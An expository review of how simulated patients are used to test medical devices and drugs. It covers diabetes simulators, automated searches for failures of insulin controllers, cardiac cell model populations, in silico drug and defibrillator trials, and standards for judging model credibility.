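The risk term is zero at the patient's normal glucose level and grows as glucose falls towards 60 mg/dl. The revised model also includes glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. In many people with type 1 diabetes, the glucagon response to low glucose weakens over the years.

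They checked the new insulin term against data from 32 patients whose glucose researchers had deliberately lowered to 50 mg/dl. The equation they used for this test left out glucagon, so they expected it to predict lower glucose than the patients had, and it did. But an equation that exaggerated insulin's effect would have passed the same test. In the 2013 version, virtual patients' glucose does stay low for longer than it would in reality, though this error is on the cautious side when testing whether a controller gives too much insulin.

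The new version also discards virtual patients who seem implausible, including those whose combination of parameters lies outside the central 95% of the distribution. This removes some patients who could not exist, but it may also remove unusual patients who could, and a test for rare harm needs to include them.

Picking the best of 100 curves after seeing the trace shows that some virtual adult can behave like the real one during one meal, but not that it would keep doing so later. Visentin found no virtual adult who matched the same person at both dinner and breakfast.

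### Changes over the day

Visentin then fitted the model to 141 traces, each about 20 hours long, from 47 people in six European centres. The fit was poor when insulin sensitivity stayed constant through the day. When sensitivity and the speed of digestion could differ between meals, the model explained 96% of the variation on average. This fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction because the parameters were adjusted to the same traces. Visentin also used measured blood insulin as an input, so the comparison did not test absorption from under the skin, which is slow and varies.

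Visentin made the virtual patients' insulin sensitivity vary during the day, using tracer measurements from 20 people who ate identical meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Sensitivity at a meal counted as low if it was below 60% of that person's highest value, which allows seven patterns. Six of the 20 people had low sensitivity at breakfast and lunch and high sensitivity at dinner. Two other patterns come from one person each, and each of those people determines how about 5% of the virtual adults behave.

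When the virtual adults repeated the experiment, their glucose rose less than the real patients' did. The average peak after breakfast was 109 mg/dl above the starting level, compared with 136 in the real patients, and after dinner it was 81 compared with 125. A statistical test found no significant difference in how the meals compared with one another, but with 20 people it could easily miss one. According to Visentin, the virtual adults' glucose rose less because they are more sensitive to insulin. One unit covers 15.9 grams of carbohydrate for them on average, but only 8.6 grams for the people in the study. A controller may therefore seem better at preventing high glucose in the simulator than it would be in patients like these.

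Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended the simulator to a whole day, including the overnight rise in glucose that many patients have, in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018). Older versions remain in use. For example, *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used the commercial version 3.2, in which insulin sensitivity does not depend on the time of day.

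### Exercise, illness, sensors and meals

The equations that Dalla Man and colleagues published have no term for exercise or illness. Exercise can lower glucose quickly, and when fitting the model, Visentin had to leave out the hours after an exercise session. Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, built a separate virtual population that includes exercise. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, this population is based on data from 20 people.

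The simulated sensors reproduce the delay, calibration errors and random noise of three devices from around 2008. One of these, the Guardian RT, was also used in the 2026 study that called the simulator approved. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors for another device with those of 56 real sensors and found no significant difference. This comparison supports the model of ordinary noise but does not cover sensors that stop sending readings.

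Meals follow whatever schedule the researcher enters, so many groups add their own variation. *Long-Term Glucose Forecasting Using a Physiological Model* lets patients misjudge carbohydrates by between −30% and +20%, and varies the speed of absorption by 30% either way. *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* instead makes insulin sensitivity rise and fall by up to 30% over each day. These ranges are reasonable guesses, but because they differ between studies, two controllers tested on the UVA/Padova simulator may have treated quite different virtual patients.

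### Smaller and rival models

The best-known small alternative is the minimal model, which Richard Bergman and colleagues published in 1979:

dG/dt = −(S_G + X)·G + S_G·G_b + D/V

dX/dt = −p₂·X + p₂·S_I·(I − I_b)

Here G and I are the concentrations of glucose and insulin, and G_b and I_b are their normal levels. X is the delayed effect of insulin, S_I is the insulin sensitivity, D is the glucose entering the blood, and V is the volume in which it spreads. S_G is the rate at which glucose returns to normal by itself. If insulin stays constant and no glucose enters, glucose settles at G_b·S_G/(S_G + X), which is half its normal level when X equals S_G.

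A single clinic test can provide enough data to estimate these few parameters for one person. The model's only nonlinear term is X·G, which makes it attractive for the proofs and searches for controller failures that researchers began later. However, the model combines the effects of the liver and muscles into one and does not describe digestion.

Roman Hovorka's group at Cambridge built a larger model from data on people with type 1 diabetes, so they did not have to extrapolate from healthy people to patients. Visentin, whose university developed the rival simulator, objects that the Cambridge data included only glucose and insulin concentrations, so an error in one parameter could hide an error in another. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a Cambridge simulator whose virtual patients differ from one another and change over time. Researchers use it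 to simulate events that are rare or would be unethical to test on people, such as lost sensor data, large calibration errors and unannounced meals.

In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022) built a testbed from existing parts. It can run either the UVA/Padova simulator or Glucosym, a simulator based on ten real adults and an equation of the same form as the minimal model. Either simulator can be connected to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin algorithm, or to a simpler rule that gives insulin at a background rate plus doses at meals. The testbed can also inject faults based on recalls and on incidents reported to the FDA.

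An optimiser adjusts the virtual patient's parameters until the simulated glucose matches a recording from a six-month trial with 168 patients. In the simulations, OpenAPS kept glucose in the safe range 93.5% of the time and the simpler rule 79.5%, compared with 66.2% in the trial. Even the simpler rule did better than the treatment in the trial, which suggests that the virtual patients are easier to treat than real people, who also exercise, fall ill and misjudge meals. Zhou and colleagues present the results as good performance by the controllers.

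### Models of one person

The fitted profiles in the testbed are a step towards digital twins, which are models adjusted to one patient's data. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) reviews work on such models and still describes the UVA/Padova simulator as the gold standard for testing artificial pancreas algorithms.

A twin can match every past reading and still mispredict the effect of a new dose. Suppose a patient takes 5 units of insulin at lunch and always walks afterwards. A model without exercise can fit the patient's glucose readings only by overestimating the insulin's effect. If a controller tested on this twin learns to give 3 units because 5 seemed too many, the patient's glucose will run high on the first day without a walk.

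A simulator built from recorded data, without equations for the body, can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose if the data do not show exactly what patients ate. People take more insulin when they eat more, so large doses and rising glucose occur together in the records. Data in which the dose varies independently of the meal would correct this, but collecting them means deliberately giving some patients too much or too little insulin, within safe limits.

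## 2011 onward: Searching for failures of insulin controllers

Simulated trials usually put many virtual patients through the same few planned days. A controller can do well on those days and still give too much insulin when a late dinner, a mistimed dose and a sensor that reads too high coincide. Falsification is an automated search for such combinations. An optimiser runs the simulation repeatedly, using each result to steer the next run towards a violation of the safety specification.

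### Scoring a run

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Choose the meals, the insulin doses, the sensor errors and, if wanted, the patient, each within a stated range.
2. Simulate the controller and the patient with these inputs.
3. Score how close the run came to violating the specification.
4. Give the score to the optimiser, which picks the next inputs.

The score is the robustness value, ρ. It is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. For "glucose always stays above 70 mg/dl", it is the smallest margin at any time t:

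ρ = min over t of (G(t) − 70)

Here are two invented runs with a reading every 20 minutes:

| Minute | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 110 | 96 | 84 | 78 | 88 | 102 | 78 − 70 = 8 |
| Run B | 80 | 66 | 61 | 64 | 74 | 90 | 61 − 70 = −9 |

Run A satisfies the specification, and so does any run whose glucose always stays within 8 mg/dl of Run A's. ρ also guides the optimiser towards failures, because it is lower for a safe run that dips to 72 mg/dl than for one that dips to 78. A yes-or-no result would be the same for both.

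"Eventually" uses the maximum, because one good moment is enough. To require that every low ends within an hour, take the best reading in each hour and then the worst of these:

ρ = min over t of [max over s from t to t + 60 of (G(s) − 70)]

In run B, the best reading is 80 in the hour from minute 0, 74 in the hour from minute 20 and 90 in the hour from minute 40. The lowest of these is 74, so ρ = 4. Glucose goes low in run B but recovers in time, by a small margin.

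Doctors mostly judge insulin treatment by the share of time glucose stays in range, which neither formula expresses. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds requirements on total time and tests them on 100 simulated glucose traces. A natural score for "at least four of the six readings are above 70" is the fourth-highest reading minus 70, which is −4 for run B.

S-TaLiRo, a tool published in 2011, automates the search for failures in models built in MATLAB and Simulink, which are widely used to design controllers. Engineers write the specification in metric temporal logic, a notation for "always" and "eventually" with time limits. The tool needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Its optimisers include simulated annealing, which changes the current inputs slightly and usually keeps changes that lower the score, and the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of runs,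 keeps the lowest-scoring ones and draws the next batch from around them.

### A night with a PID controller

Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, used S-TaLiRo on an overnight controller of a common type called PID (proportional-integral-derivative). Every five minutes it computes an insulin rate:

r = Kp·(G − 100) + Ki·(sum of past differences from 100) + Kd·(rate of change of G) − γ·(insulin still active)

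The pump delivers r, but never less than zero or more than a set maximum. The wearer still doses for meals by hand.

The simulated night starts at 7 pm. Dinner comes within an hour and contains 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate, and a snack of up to 40 grams may follow three to five hours after the start. The wearer may dose up to 15 minutes early or late. Each sensor reading may be up to 20 mg/dl too high or too low. This gives about 130 inputs, nearly all of them sensor errors. The Dalla Man meal model represents the patient, and the search does not vary its parameters. The search therefore tests one virtual patient over many evenings, unlike a simulated trial, which tests many patients on one schedule.

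| Specification | Worst run found | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 | About 75 | 3,200 s |
| Never above 350 | 472, a violation | Under 5 s |
| No insulin from the controller at or below 90 | Violation | About 90 s |
| Not above 200 near waking | 180 | 3,500 s |
| Not above 240 for three hours | Violation | Under 3 s |
| Not below 70 for 150 minutes | Stays below about 85 | 3,550 s |

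Cameron and colleagues report running times instead of numbers of simulations. They present the controller as an illustration and expect better tuning to improve its results.

The input ranges explain much of this table. The dinner dose varies from 0 to 0.01 units per gram, so the wearer takes at most 1.5 units for 150 grams of carbohydrate. The average virtual adult in the UVA/Padova simulator would need about 9.4. The range may be a misprint, although *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, a later review by Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, repeats it. If it is correct, a peak of 472 is expected after so small a dose and is weak evidence about the controller. The range would also weaken the reassuring results, because the search would never have tried too large a dinner dose, an obvious cause of low blood sugar at night.

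The insulin rule is "if glucose is at or below 90, then the insulin rate is zero". Almost any controller that aims for 100 would break it with a sensor that reads 20 too high. When true glucose is 85, the controller receives 105, which is above its target, and may give insulin. The robustness value is also a poor guide to danger. Under the standard scoring, a run with 0.5 units an hour at a glucose of 85 and one with the same rate at 60 both get −0.5, though the second is far more dangerous.

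### The overnight software in clinical trials

The second study ran a controller's real software, without simplifying it, while the controller was in phase II clinical trials. Kumar's master's thesis, *Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas* (2016), gives the details, and Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues published the work in a journal as *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system* (2017).

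This controller predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead with a Kalman filter, which estimates the current level and trend from noisy readings. It then stops the pump, adds insulin or leaves the programmed background rate alone. It stops the pump when the prediction falls below 80 and restarts it when the prediction rises above 100. To prevent long gaps in treatment, it can stop the pump for at most 120 minutes in any 150 and at most 180 minutes a night.

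Kumar used the same patient model with 127 inputs, 120 of them sensor errors, and ran S-TaLiRo up to seven times for each of ten specifications. This time the meal doses ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 units per gram, which is realistic for the virtual adults. S-TaLiRo found violations of eight specifications.

In the most worrying failure, the pump resumed insulin while glucose was at or below 70 mg/dl, although the controller had not reached its limits on stopping insulin. Kumar traced this to a pattern of sensor errors that looked like rising glucose. Suppose true glucose stays at 68 while the error drifts from −20 to +20 over 20 minutes. The readings climb from 48 to 88, or 2 mg/dl a minute, and extending that line gives 148 half an hour later. The controller's Kalman filter smooths the readings, so its prediction would be lower, but it only has to pass 100 for the pump to resume insulin.

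Kumar suggests making the filter less sensitive to noise, or requiring a minimum glucose level before insulin resumes. If the sensor never reads more than 20 too high, for example, a reading of at least 90 means that glucose under the skin, where the sensor sits, is at least 70. Blood glucose can still be lower than that while it is falling, because the sensor lags behind it. A higher threshold would also keep the pump off for longer after harmless dips.

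One simulated night violated all three specifications on high glucose. Sensor errors stopped the pump while glucose was above 300, the dinner dose was too small, and the controller did not add enough insulin to make up for it.

Kumar also tested the controller without a simulated patient. S-TaLiRo instead supplied the glucose readings as a smooth curve between 50 and 300 mg/dl that changed by at most 5 mg/dl a minute. The curve does not respond to insulin, so this test can check only the controller's own rules, but it runs much faster. Kumar reports violations of six of seven rules, including extra insulin while glucose was falling faster than 2 mg/dl a minute. In eight hours of searching, S-TaLiRo found no case of extra insulin when glucose was below 90 mg/dl.

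One of the six violations may show the controller working correctly. The rule requires the pump to be off whenever glucose is below 70, but the printed formula forbids it from being off at that level, and the caption of the example describes a pump that is off.

### What each violation means

A violation can come from a fault in the controller, a patient who could not exist or a day that would not happen. The specification itself can also ask for too much:

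| Violation | Cause | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin resumes at or below 70 | Errors that resemble a rise | A weakness of the controller, if real sensors err in this way |
| Pump stops above 300 | Sensor errors | The same |
| Glucose above 180 for over 70% of the run | Dinner dose too small | A bad evening that this controller cannot repair |
| Pump off for less than 70% of the time spent low | May follow from the limits on stopping | Possibly a conflict between the specification and the design |
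| Low with the controller, but above 80 without it | The controller's actions | Harm done by the device, in the model |

In the fourth row, if low blood sugar lasted five hours, software working as designed could keep the pump off for at most three of them, or 60%. The last row is the most informative because it compares two simulations with the same meals and meal doses, so an unusual dinner alone cannot explain the difference. Such a comparison is hard to make in a clinic because researchers cannot repeat a patient's night under identical conditions.

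Kumar considers the sensor errors the main cause of the violations and calls for more realistic limits on them. The simulation draws each error separately from the whole range, whereas a real sensor's errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. Kumar also names the patient model as a possible source of error because it lacks the hormonal responses that raise low glucose, though these responses are weak in many real patients.

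Fraser Cameron and Wayne Bequette, who had developed the controller, co-wrote the 2017 paper, which proposes changes to the software. Both also contributed to the later review, which calls formal specification and verification "mostly irrelevant" to the development of artificial pancreas systems so far. The review would probably have described a major redesign if the violations had led to one.

The group used data to make the simulated days more plausible. Sankaranarayanan's *In-Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms* lists a US nutrition survey for meals, a US time-use survey for sleep, and comparisons with laboratory measurements for sensor errors. The nutrition survey covers nearly 90,000 people without type 1 diabetes. They don't have to count carbohydrates or eat to treat low blood sugar, so their meals are an imperfect substitute for those of people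 with the disease.

### When the search finds nothing

A falsifier either finds a violation or returns "unknown". Kushner and colleagues contrast this with an ideal verifier, which would always prove or disprove the specification but cannot exist for such systems in general. The project poster *Model-Based In-Silico Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, by Sankaranarayanan, Cameron and colleagues, describes "exhaustive simulation of millions" of meal and insulin patterns. Millions of runs do not exhaust the possibilities, because even two values for each of 130 inputs would give about 10³⁹ combinations.

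A search that finds no violation still gives the designer the lowest score it found. In Cameron and colleagues' worst run for low glucose, the level fell to about 75, which disproves "never below 80". A different optimiser or a longer search might have found a lower value. Simple random sampling found the worst run for all three specifications that the search did not disprove, which suggests that guiding the search with an optimiser did not help much for them.

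Coverage measures show which parts of the input space a search has tried. A grid with five values for each of the eight inputs that describe meals and doses has 390,625 points, which would take one processor about nine days at two seconds a run. The grid would reveal an untested region, such as large late dinners with early doses, but a violation could still lie between two points. Ruling that out requires a limit on how much glucose can change between neighbouring points. If every grid point has a robustness value of at least 5, and glucose differs by at most 4 between any input and its nearest grid point, the specification holds everywhere in between. Reachability methods, which compute all possible glucose levels at once, aim for this kind of guarantee.

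Probability estimates answer a different question, namely how often a failure would occur. For this, the simulated nights have to be a random sample from a realistic distribution. An optimiser deliberately seeks out rare nights, so the share of its runs that fail is not a probability. If N random nights contain no violation, then with 95% confidence the probability of a violation is below about:

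3/N

After 3,000 nights without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.1% per night, which would still allow up to 100 violations a night among 100,000 users. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of meals and sensor errors.

### Recalls

Records of real failures can help check whether these searches look for the right problems. Zhou and colleagues counted 48 recalls of glucose monitors and 44 of insulin pumps from 2012 to 2021. For their testbed, they grouped 30 recall records into three simulated faults: a value becomes zero (8 records), a value stops updating (7), or a value is wrong by some amount (15). Simulating these faults shows how a controller handles them but does not discover new ones.

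The table compares two of their examples with three recalls from 2023 to 2025:

| Recall | Fault | What a patient model could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump handset, 2020 | After about two months of use, the dose calculator failed to subtract active insulin correctly | The resulting low, but only if someone simulated the slowed handset |
| Glucose sensor, 2020 | The cancer drug hydroxyurea could raise the readings | The overdose, but not the effect of the drug on the sensor |
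| Insulet's Omnipod 5 Android app, 2023 | It could drop a decimal point typed at the start of a dose | The harm from the larger dose, but not the typing fault |
| Tandem's t:connect iPhone app, 2024 | It crashed and restarted repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery | How fast glucose rises once the pump stops |
| Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, 2025 | Some gave falsely low readings | The effect of withheld insulin, but not the defect |

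In the Omnipod case, a wearer who typed .5 could receive 5 units. For somebody whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dl per unit, the extra 4.5 units would lower it by about 180 mg/dl. Finding this fault does not require a patient model, and the methods that Harrison and colleagues used on the keys of a hospital pump suit it better. The battery fault lay in the interaction between a phone and a pump, and the two falsification studies modelled neither device.

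The sensor recalls come closest to what falsification can test, but the studies' inputs make such faults hard to find. If errors are independent and uniform between −20 and +20 mg/dl, the probability that 12 readings in a row are all at least 10 mg/dl too low is (1/4)¹², or about one in 17 million, so a random search would almost never simulate a sensor that reads low for a given hour. Replacing the 120 separate errors with a constant offset, a slow drift and some noise would make nights with long runs of low readings common and leave the optimiser far fewer inputs to search. The simulation would also have to allow errors larger than 20 mg/dl to cover a defective sensor.

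Kushner and colleagues had already identified the connections between sensor, algorithm and pump as a hazard. For example, if the pump does not report a dose that the wearer gave by hand, the algorithm underestimates the active insulin and may give more. They write that such adverse events are known anecdotally from clinical trials but have received little attention in research, and that most of these interfaces are proprietary.

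## 2009 onward: Populations of models and virtual trials

The falsification studies of insulin controllers simulated many different evenings for one virtual patient, whereas heart modellers have mostly run the same experiment on many versions of the patient. By 2009 researchers were varying the strengths of the electrical currents in models of heart cells, and from 2013 they used recordings from real cells to decide which versions to keep. Others have run simulated clinical trials of drugs and devices on these collections of models.

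### What averaging loses

During each beat, the voltage across a heart cell's membrane rises sharply and then falls back, a cycle called the action potential. Sodium, calcium and potassium flow through channels in the membrane, and a cell model has an equation for each current, with a conductance that sets its strength. Modellers traditionally averaged recordings from many cells and fitted one set of conductances to the average.

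Averaging the voltage traces of several cells can produce a trace that matches none of them. If one cell returns to its resting voltage after 200 ms and another after 400 ms, the average falls halfway at 200 ms, stays there, and falls the rest of the way at 400 ms. Averaging parameters can fail too. In a model nerve cell with five conductances, many combinations produce bursts with a single spike, but a cell with the mean of those conductances fires three spikes per burst. This happens because the single-spike combinations form a curved region, and their mean lies outside it.

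Different parameters can also give the same output. Here is an invented cell with two currents:

D = 300 + 100·(a − b)

In a heart cell, a calcium current keeps the voltage up during the action potential and a potassium current brings it down. The action potential lasts 300 ms in a cell with both currents at half their typical strength, and also in a cell with both at 1.5 times their typical strength. A drug that blocks half the potassium current lengthens it to 325 ms in the first cell and 375 ms in the second. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the drug-free recordings, because the two durations were the same.

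Real cells differ a great deal. *Combined experimental and computational investigation into inter-subject variability in cardiac electrophysiology* (Britton, 2015) compared recordings from seven rabbit hearts under identical conditions. The time the voltage took to recover by 40% ranged from 42 ms in one heart to 242 ms in another. Changing each parameter of an existing model by 30% in either direction, a common allowance for natural variation, produced a much smaller spread.

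### 10,000 candidates and 213 survivors

Britton, Bueno-Orovio and colleagues (2013), in *Experimentally-calibrated population of models predicts and explains inter-subject variability*, therefore built a population of models. They took the equations of one model of a rabbit Purkinje cell, the type that carries the electrical signal quickly through the ventricles, and generated 10,000 sets of parameters for them. To cover each parameter's full range, they divided it into equal intervals and sampled from every one. They simulated each version at three pacing rates and discarded it if any output, such as the duration of the action potential or the resting voltage, fell outside the range measured in real fibres.

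Only 213 versions remained. Among them, several conductances still varied by up to ±100%, because a strong current in one direction can compensate for a strong current in the other, as in the invented cell.

Britton and colleagues selected the 213 models using only drug-free recordings, then tested them by simulating four concentrations of dofetilide, a drug that blocks one potassium current. The population reproduced both the average lengthening of the action potential and the spread among six real fibres. This is better evidence than a close fit, because a population with the wrong balance of currents could have matched the drug-free recordings and failed this test. But the test covered one drug with a well-known target, and all the fibres came from the same set of experiments.

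The number of models kept depends heavily on what the researchers measure. *All-Optical Electrophysiology Refines Populations of In Silico Human iPSC-CMs for Drug Evaluation* describes a similar selection for heart cells grown from human stem cells, starting with 30,000 candidate models. Voltage recordings alone left 969, and calcium recordings alone left 5,030. Only 477 matched both, so about half of the models that matched the voltage recordings did not match the calcium recordings.

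A measured range also misses part of the real variation. The lowest and highest of n independent measurements enclose, on average, this share of the population:

(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The range of 6 measurements covers 71% of cells on average, and the range of 12 covers 85%. A filter based on so few fibres rejects models of real but unusual cells, which are often the ones that matter for safety. A population of models also treats each cell as fixed, but the balance of currents in a single cell changes with the time of day, drugs and disease, according to the review *Variability in cardiac electrophysiology*.

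### Sixty-two drugs in 1,213 virtual cells

Some drugs can trigger torsades de pointes, a fast ventricular rhythm that can be fatal. Companies test for this risk partly on animal hearts. In *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models*, Passini, Britton and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the risk with 1,213 models of human ventricular cells. They varied nine conductances between zero and twice their usual value and kept versions whose action potentials matched recordings from undiseased hearts.

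For each of 62 drugs, they reduced the currents according to laboratory measurements of how strongly the drug blocks each type of channel. They simulated concentrations up to 100 times the highest that patients normally reach. They classified a drug as risky if even one of the 1,213 cells failed to recover its resting voltage normally at any concentration.

| | Drugs with a known, possible or conditional risk | Drugs counted as safe |
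|---|---|---|
| Classified as risky | 32 | 2 |
| Classified as safe | 5 | 23 |

The classification was right for 55 drugs, or 89%. It caught all 24 drugs in the highest risk category, and the five that it missed either cause the arrhythmia only in special circumstances or have not been firmly shown to cause it. The same rule was right for 48% when applied to the single average cell, and caught only about one in six of the high-risk drugs, since a typical cell tolerates doses that a vulnerable one does not. A simpler rule, which flags any drug that lengthens the average cell's action potential by more than 6%, was right for 77%.

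The animal figure in the paper's title comes from a separate study of isolated rabbit hearts, whose predictions were right for 75% of 64 drugs. The two studies tested different lists of drugs, so the 14-point gap could partly reflect easier drugs in the simulated trial. The score also depends on the dose limit. A higher limit catches more risky drugs but flags more safe ones, and the two false alarms, lidocaine and mexiletine, appeared only at 100 times the normal concentration. A stricter test would fix the limit in advance and apply it to new drugs. Four of the researchers worked for the drug company Janssen. *Cross clinical-experimental-computational qualification of in silico drug trials*, a later study of human Purkinje cells, also reports better predictions from simulation than from rabbit experiments.

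### Possible cells and common cells

The rule that one abnormal cell is enough to flag a drug tests only whether a dangerous response is possible. Passini and colleagues also computed a risk score from the share of cells that behaved abnormally. That score requires each kind of cell to be as common in the model population as it is in people, which selection by range does not ensure.

In the invented cell, let a and b each take any value from 0 to 2 with equal probability. Suppose that real cells have durations of 200 to 400 ms, and that most are short. Selection by range keeps 75% of the candidates. Matching the distribution means discarding more of them, until short and long cells are as common as in the data. Then the drug halves the potassium current, and durations above 400 ms count as dangerous:

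| Duration without the drug | Real cells | Selected by range | Matched to the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 ms | 70% | 21% | 70% |
| 250–350 ms | 25% | 58% | 25% |
| 350–400 ms | 5% | 21% | 5% |
| Dangerous with the drug | Unknown | 17% | 5% |

Both populations show that the drug can be dangerous, but their estimates of how often differ by a factor of more than three. The 17% comes largely from how the researcher drew a and b.

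The 5% also depends on an assumption about how common each value of b is among cells with the same duration, because the data show only how common each duration is. If b were 0.5 in every real cell, the drug would add 25 ms, and only cells above 375 ms would be in danger. If b were 1 in every real cell, it would add 50 ms, and all cells above 350 ms would be in danger.

Lawson, Drovandi and colleagues (2018), in *Unlocking data sets by calibrating populations of models to data density*, matched populations of models to the distribution of measurements from human atrial cells. They used 469 recordings from 363 patients, some with a normal rhythm and some with chronic atrial fibrillation, in which the atria beat fast and irregularly. Their algorithm concentrated its samples where the data were dense, then removed models until the joint distribution of seven measured features nearly matched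 the recordings. This left 327 of 1,938 models for patients with a normal rhythm.

They then asked which currents differ between the two groups of patients, and compared the answers with direct laboratory measurements that they had not used for the fitting:

| Current | Measured change in atrial fibrillation | Matched to the distribution | Selected by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient outward potassium | −70% | −85% | −51% |
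| Ultra-rapid potassium | −50% | −40% | −6% |
| L-type calcium | −70% | −36% | No change |
| Inward rectifier potassium | +100% | +29% | +33% |
| Sodium–calcium exchanger | +40% | +41% | −18% |
| Slow potassium | +100% | No change | No change |

Matching the distribution recovered more of the changes than selecting by range, which got the direction of the exchanger's change wrong. The two groups' ranges overlap even though their typical cells differ, so selecting by range loses that difference.

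The method requires enough recordings to estimate a distribution in seven dimensions, and Lawson and colleagues recommend using ranges instead when data are scarce. The model must also be able to reproduce the data. In their model, the speed of the initial voltage rise was tied to its height. Real cells showed almost no such link, and no selection of conductances could remove it from the model, so they gave that feature less weight in the fit.

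Some unrealistic cells also remained in the population. When Lawson and colleagues blocked a potassium current, as drugs for atrial fibrillation do, action potentials returned to a normal duration in 95% of the diseased cells but became even shorter in a few. The group traced this to an unrealistically weak sodium–potassium pump in those few cells, which had looked normal without the drug. The median conductances gave a single cell that resembled the patients' cells better than the original model did. Taking the median worked because the remaining values clustered around one centre and were not strongly correlated.

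### A defibrillator trial on virtual hearts

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart to stop a dangerously fast rhythm in the ventricles. A fast rhythm that starts in the atria usually needs no shock, but the device can have difficulty distinguishing the two, and unnecessary shocks are painful and harmful. Manufacturers use different algorithms to distinguish them. A clinical trial, the Rhythm ID Going Head-to-Head Trial (RIGHT), compared two devices, and the result was the opposite of what its designers had expected.

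The Penn group that had built the pacemaker heart models repeated the comparison on a computer. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The group modelled the heart as a network of points and paths, drew the timing parameters uniformly from ranges in the medical literature, and produced 11,400 hearts that covered 19 kinds of arrhythmia. It then ran its own implementations of the two detection algorithms on these hearts and counted the wrong decisions. The two algorithms ranked in the same order as in RIGHT.

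*Creation and application of virtual patient cohorts of heart models* points out that the group ran the simulation after the trial. The trial's designers could have used it as a warning if it had come first. A match with a known result is weaker evidence than a prediction, and this match is a single comparison with two possible rankings.

The mix of arrhythmias is the weakest part of the virtual trial. Suppose algorithm A is wrong in 10% of episodes of one rhythm and 2% of another, and algorithm B in 4% and 6%. If both rhythms are equally common, A is wrong in 6% of episodes and B in 5%. If the first rhythm makes up only 20% of episodes, A is wrong in 3.6% and B in 5.6%, so the ranking reverses. Uniform sampling can show which hearts a device misdiagnoses, but estimating how common those hearts are requires patient data. The Penn group later added a method for measuring how much its conclusion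 depends on such assumptions.

A manufacturer can also add virtual patients to a real trial. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a method for estimating how often pacing or defibrillator leads fracture, in which the weight of the virtual patients depends on how well they agree with the real ones. In a simple version, with f fractures among n real patients, a simulated fracture rate p, and n₀ as the number of real patients that the simulation counts for:

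estimated rate = (f + n₀·p)/(n + n₀)

With 4 fractures in 200 patients, a simulated rate of 3% and n₀ = 100, the estimate is 7/300, or 2.3%. If the simulation disagrees with the trial, n₀ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the rate in the real patients. The method treats a simulated rate that is too low as worse than one that is too high, because a rate that is too low would make the device look safer than it is.

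Simulating large numbers of virtual patients does not make up for missing knowledge. Medtronic simulated 50 million patients to predict whether the small hooks that hold its Micra pacemaker inside the heart would break from fatigue. The simulations modeled the forces on the hooks but not the heart itself. Running so many simulations makes the computed fracture rate very precise, but the rate will still be wrong if the assumed forces are wrong.

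A model's results may also fail to predict what happens to a patient. *In Silico TRials guide optimal stratification of ATrIal FIbrillation patients* compares 12 treatments in 800 virtual patients, with seven simulated seconds per run. According to the paper, it is unclear whether such short runs can predict the return of the arrhythmia, which clinical trials follow over much longer periods.

### Judging a cohort

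In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging whether a model of a medical device is credible enough for a particular use. In the standard, "verification" means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which is a much narrower task than proving a device safe. "Validation" means comparing the results with measurements. The standard lists 23 factors to consider, including software quality and how closely the validation resembles the intended use. Users choose how rigorous to be on each factor, with more rigour where a wrong decision could do more harm.

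V&V 40 assumes a model is validated by a single comparison, typically with a laboratory test of the device. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models in device submissions builds on it and accepts eight categories of evidence. Three of these are kinds of validation: against bench tests, against individual people or animals, and against the statistics of a population.

Pathmanathan and colleagues, from the FDA, Medtronic and British research institutes, applied the guidance to virtual trials, though they do not speak for the agency. Developers often validate one model, perhaps with average parameters, against average clinical data. A model with average parameters may not reproduce the average clinical result. Even if it does, the match can show that the equations are reasonable, but not that the virtual cohort includes the range of patients who will receive the device.

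They describe two ways to check the whole cohort. When each virtual patient represents a real one, developers can divide that person's data, build the model from one part and test it on the rest. One group did this for seven patients' left atria, with one pacing sequence to fit each model and another to test it. Most cohorts contain invented patients, including the 300 in the diabetes simulator, so developers can only compare distributions. The result then needs interpretation:

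| Difference between the cohort and real patients | Possible cause | Use that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Different average | Model error, or too few people in either group | Some safety questions, if the cohort overstates the harm |
| Too little spread | The cohort leaves out real variation, or measurement errors widen the clinical data | Planning a trial, but not replacing it |
| Too much spread | Independent sampling of parameters that are linked in real people | Testing safety at the extremes |
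| Outputs that do not vary together as they do in people | A missing mechanism | Hard to say before finding the cause |

Too much spread resembles an over-approximation, but a wide cohort is still a finite sample and can leave out the patient who matters.

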